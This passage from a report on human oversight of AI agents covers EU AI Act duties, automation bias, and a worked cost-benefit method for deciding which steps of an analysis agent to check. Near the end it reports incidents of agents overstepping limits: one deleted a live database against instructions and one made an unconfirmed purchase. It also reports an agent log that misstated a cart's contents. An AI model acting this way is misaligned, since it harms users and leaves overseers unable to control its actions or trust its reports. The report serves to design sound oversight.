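- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

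These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The bus-lane agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it writes a policy report. An agent that controlled traffic signals might, because the list includes safety components in road traffic management.

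For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that nobody act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second reviewer helps, but less with the errors that are hardest to see. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues measured for the six silent defects in the programming study, two people reviewing independently would both miss a defect about 41% of the time, compared with 60% for one reviewer. Both would miss the hardest defect 84% of the time.

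The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Participants in the programming study had also been warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Article 14's general requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers have to catch. A provider could supply evidence of effectiveness by giving trained overseers a mixture of right and wrong outputs under realistic time pressure, then publishing how many of each they accepted.

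## Deciding which steps to check: a worked example

The analyst can't check everything, but she can compare what each check would save with what it would cost. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that a step contains an error, *d* is the detection rate (the chance that the check finds an error if there is one), *L* is the loss she avoids by finding it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

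The table applies this rule to the bus-lane task. All the figures are invented, and losses, savings and checking times are in minutes of work. An error that forces the department to redo the study adds 600 minutes of work, or ten hours. The last column gives the break-even error probability, *c*/(*dL*), above which a check is expected to save more time than it takes.

| Check | Error | Detection | Loss | Average saving | Cost | Break-even |
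|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the interpretation | 10% | 90% | 600 | 54 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Check the choice of dataset | 8% | 80% | 600 | 38.4 | 15 | 3.1% |
| Spot-check the cleaned data | 10% | 30% | 400 | 12 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Rerun the analysis | 5% | 70% | 600 | 21 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Check the citations | 20% | 90% | 200 | 36 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Reread the summary | 5% | 60% | 100 | 3 | 10 | 16.7% |
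| Check the cleaning in full | 10% | 50% | 400 | 20 | 60 | 30% |

The first five checks are worth doing. Together they take 62 minutes and save about 161 on average. Rereading the summary isn't worth doing because errors there are rare and quick to fix, and the full check of the cleaning takes three times as much time as it saves.

Without any checks, the chance that all six steps are right is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 54%. A check lowers a step's error probability from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*), provided the analyst corrects what she finds. Confirming the interpretation, for example, lowers it from 10% to 1%. After the five checks, the chance that everything is right is 83%. The largest remaining risk is in the cleaning, where the spot-check leaves a 7% chance of an error. If the operator could automate the full check so that it took less than 18 minutes, it would be better than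 the spot-check.

The detection rates may be too high, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects. If every rate is half as high, the same five checks raise the chance of a fully correct report to only 67%. The spot-check then takes 10 minutes to save 6, and the rerun takes 20 to save 10.5, so neither is worth doing. Dropping both shortens the checking by half an hour and lowers the chance of a fully correct report by only two points, to 65%.

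### Which check comes first

If the analyst has less than 62 minutes, she can rank the checks by minutes saved per minute of checking. Confirming the interpretation saves 10.8, checking the citations 3.0, checking the dataset 2.6, the spot-check 1.2 and the rerun about 1.1. The citations are twice as likely to be wrong as the interpretation, but a wrong interpretation loses her three times as much time and is quicker to check. A method based only on uncertainty leaves out both the time lost and the time needed to check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), for instance, divides peer review into ten aspects and sends human reviewers to those where the AI is least certain.

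*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula as the rule here. It ranks answers by the probability of an error, multiplied by how readily a reviewer could correct the error and how much it matters, divided by the resources the review takes. The method was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is nearly the minimum possible. But the answers chosen by review value included about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct using the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

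The test involved no human reviewers, and the team itself decided how correctable each type of error was. Worryingly, the ranking selected nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the overly broad claims. In the bus-lane report, a reviewer following it might correct a wrong percentage but leave in a claim about the whole city that rests on data from one road.

The analyst also has to decide when to check. She should confirm the interpretation before the agent starts, because every later step depends on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scheduling checks during a task. In its model, a user who finds something wrong at a checkpoint looks back through the steps since the last one and corrects the first error, and the agent redoes everything from there. Frequent checkpoints take time even when nothing is wrong, but when they are further apart,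 the user has more steps to search and the agent may have more work to redo. The method works backwards from the end of the task, finding for each step the next checkpoint that minimises the expected time remaining.

They tested it with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 with checks along the way. The extra checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The comparison apparently includes only runs with an error. At the accuracies the team chose, about a third of runs would have no error, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down.

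The analyst needs to decide whether to check, but Zhou and colleagues' method only determines when to check. It always includes a final check, which they assume exposes any error. They also assume that all earlier steps are correct once a later one passes. That may be reasonable for a shopping cart, but an average journey time can look right even if the agent chose the wrong dataset.

Automated checks have a similar trade-off. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a checker that tests the work every *k* steps and sends the agent back to the last good point if it finds an error. If the checker is perfect, a task of *n* steps costs on average

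(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *v*) / (1 − *e*)ᵏ

where *e* is the error rate per step and *v* is the cost of a check, measured in steps. Suppose a task has 60 steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a check costs as much as three steps. Checking every step costs the equivalent of 253 steps, checking every sixth costs 122, and checking only at the end costs 1,367.

Checking every step may add little. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without step-by-step verification and 76.0% with it, at 2.32 times the cost.

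### Who can supply the figures

The operator can estimate most of the error and detection rates, but it needs different evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence for its figures | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A record of how often past users corrected the reading that the agent reported | The operator; only the analyst knows what she meant this time |
| Dataset | Tests that list the datasets in different orders; the action log, which shows the choice, and the reasoning, which may explain it | The operator; the analyst, if she can see the log |
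| Cleaning | Tests with planted faults, such as a missing month; row counts in the log | The operator |
| Analysis | Tests on past schemes whose effects are well established | The operator, with help from transport experts |
| Citations | A sample of claims from past reports, compared with their sources | Either |
| Summary | A sample of past summaries, compared with the results behind them | The operator; the analyst, if she has the results |

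Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how an operator could use expert judgments to decide what to release without review. A system answers pilot tasks and a second model scores each answer. Experts then grade the answers that scored high enough to pass. The method uses these grades to choose a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts, so that the error rate among released answers stays below a set limit with a chosen level of confidence. Everything else goes to a person.

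On questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors, the share of tasks that the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. This is good evidence against substituting a model's scores for expert grades. However, the guarantee holds only while the model, the scorer and the mix of tasks stay the same. The method accepts or rejects whole answers, so the analyst couldn't use it to decide which step to check.

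An overall success rate can't replace these figures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The operator usually can't estimate the losses, because it doesn't know what the city will do with the report. The analyst knows this and can time her own checks, but she has seen too few runs to estimate error rates. So neither can do the calculation alone. The operator should publish its error rates and the tasks it measured them on, automate quick checks such as counting rows and finding dead links, and give the analyst access to the action log. The analyst should tell the agent what the report is for, confirm its interpretation, and check any steps that depend on knowing the road.

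### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The 54% is right if errors in different steps are independent. If they aren't, the same six error rates could give a true chance from 42%, if no two errors ever occur in the same report, to 80%, if errors occur together as often as possible. After the five checks, the range narrows to between 82% and 93%, provided the detection rates hold. They may not, because checks can miss the same errors, just as similar model judges do. If the analyst reruns the analysis on the agent's cleaned file, she will reproduce the effect of any bad filter.

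Adding up the savings also assumes that the losses are separate. If the agent misread the question and chose the wrong dataset, the department would redo the study once, but the table counts 600 minutes for each error. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models the extreme case, where the work has value only if every stage is right. Catching one error is then worth less whenever another stage may be wrong. Suppose the bus-lane report is worth 600 minutes if all six steps are right and nothing otherwise. If the analyst has already done the other four checks, the rerun raises the chance of a fully correct report from 80% to 83%. That increase is worth about 18 minutes, so the rerun no longer justifies the 20 minutes it takes.

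Checks with small margins are also sensitive to false alarms. If the rerun wrongly flags an error in 10% of sound analyses, and the analyst spends 20 minutes investigating each false alarm, this adds 1.9 minutes to the average time the check takes, which is more than the rerun's one-minute advantage.

The error probabilities are uncertain too. If an operator found five errors in 100 past analyses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The rerun's break-even rate of 4.8% falls within that range, so the operator can't tell whether the rerun is worthwhile. But confirming the interpretation is clearly worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1%.

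An operator can learn the rates as it goes. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark's success rate and updating it after each success or failure. If the operator gives a starting error rate of 5% the same weight as 20 observed runs, one new error raises the estimate to 9.5%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that learns where human checking helps most while it allocates the checks. It matched the accuracy of an even allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one setting and 4.5% fewer in another. A few checks that don't seem worthwhile can still be useful, because they may show that the assumed error rate was wrong.

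Losses that fall on other people are the hardest to estimate. If the city extends the lanes because of a bad analysis and 5,000 passengers each lose two minutes, they lose 10,000 minutes in a day. The analyst's figure of 600 minutes doesn't include this loss. If a cleaning error caused a loss of 10,000 minutes, the full check would save 200 minutes more than the spot-check and take only 50 minutes longer.

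A department that counted only its own time would therefore check too little. It also shouldn't decide alone how much risk passengers bear. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software, recommends spending scarce human effort on resolving ambiguous requirements, deciding which consequences are acceptable and approving what goes live. For the bus lanes, elected councillors could decide once what evidence an extension requires, and the analyst could apply that standard to each report.

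### If the agent can publish or spend money

So far, the agent has only written a report, which the analyst can discard. Suppose it can also publish the report on the city's website, and every loss becomes ten times larger because other people may act on the report before anyone corrects it. Rereading the summary takes 10 minutes and now saves 30. The full check of the cleaning also becomes worthwhile, since it takes 50 minutes longer than the spot-check but saves 80 minutes more. The six checks take 122 minutes in total, but the chance that everything is right rises only to 88%.

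More checking is therefore not enough. The operator should also change what the agent may do, for example by letting it prepare a draft but requiring a person to publish it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. Checks also need to come before irreversible steps, since a later checkpoint can only document the result, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

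*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to each tool call. Its system multiplies the probability of failure by the severity of the consequences, then chooses a response based on the resources it would take and the risk that would remain. The available responses depend on whether the action can be reversed. The agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, but an irreversible payment may need human approval.

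In a simulation with equal computing power, 14.8% of runs caused a serious harmful side effect when the system chose which actions to check by uncertainty alone, compared with 7.0% under CASEL. Ranking actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with CASEL's 8.7%. When the system could respond only by verifying an action, 15.5% of runs caused such a side effect, so most of the benefit came from matching the response to the action. The team assumed that human approval would miss only 4% of errors. Real reviewers miss far more, so the simulation probably overstates how well approval works.

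For some actions, no available check is reliable enough to justify going ahead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does next. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a notice the agent wants to publish is wrong, and holding it back would lose 60 minutes. A 10-minute check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the notice is right or wrong. If publishing a wrong notice would lose less than about 410 minutes, the agent should publish without checking. If it would lose between about 410 and 8,300 minutes, the agent should check and publish only if the notice passes. Above about 8,300 minutes, it should skip the check and hold the notice back, because even a pass would leave too much risk.

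The rule also needs a hard limit to guard against rare disasters, because a good average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If the bus-lane agent can buy traffic data, its operator should enforce a spending cap through the payment account, where the agent can't override it.

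Below the cap, approvals should be few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of reviewer fatigue that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, because routine requests use up the attention reviewers need for dangerous ones. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a sensible compromise on a platform for scientific computing. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely and make changes within the user's own project, but they must ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The bus-lane agent could similarly search and analyse freely but ask before each purchase or publication.

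The person who approves a purchase should see the order itself. In a pizza-ordering task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart, when the browser showed two.
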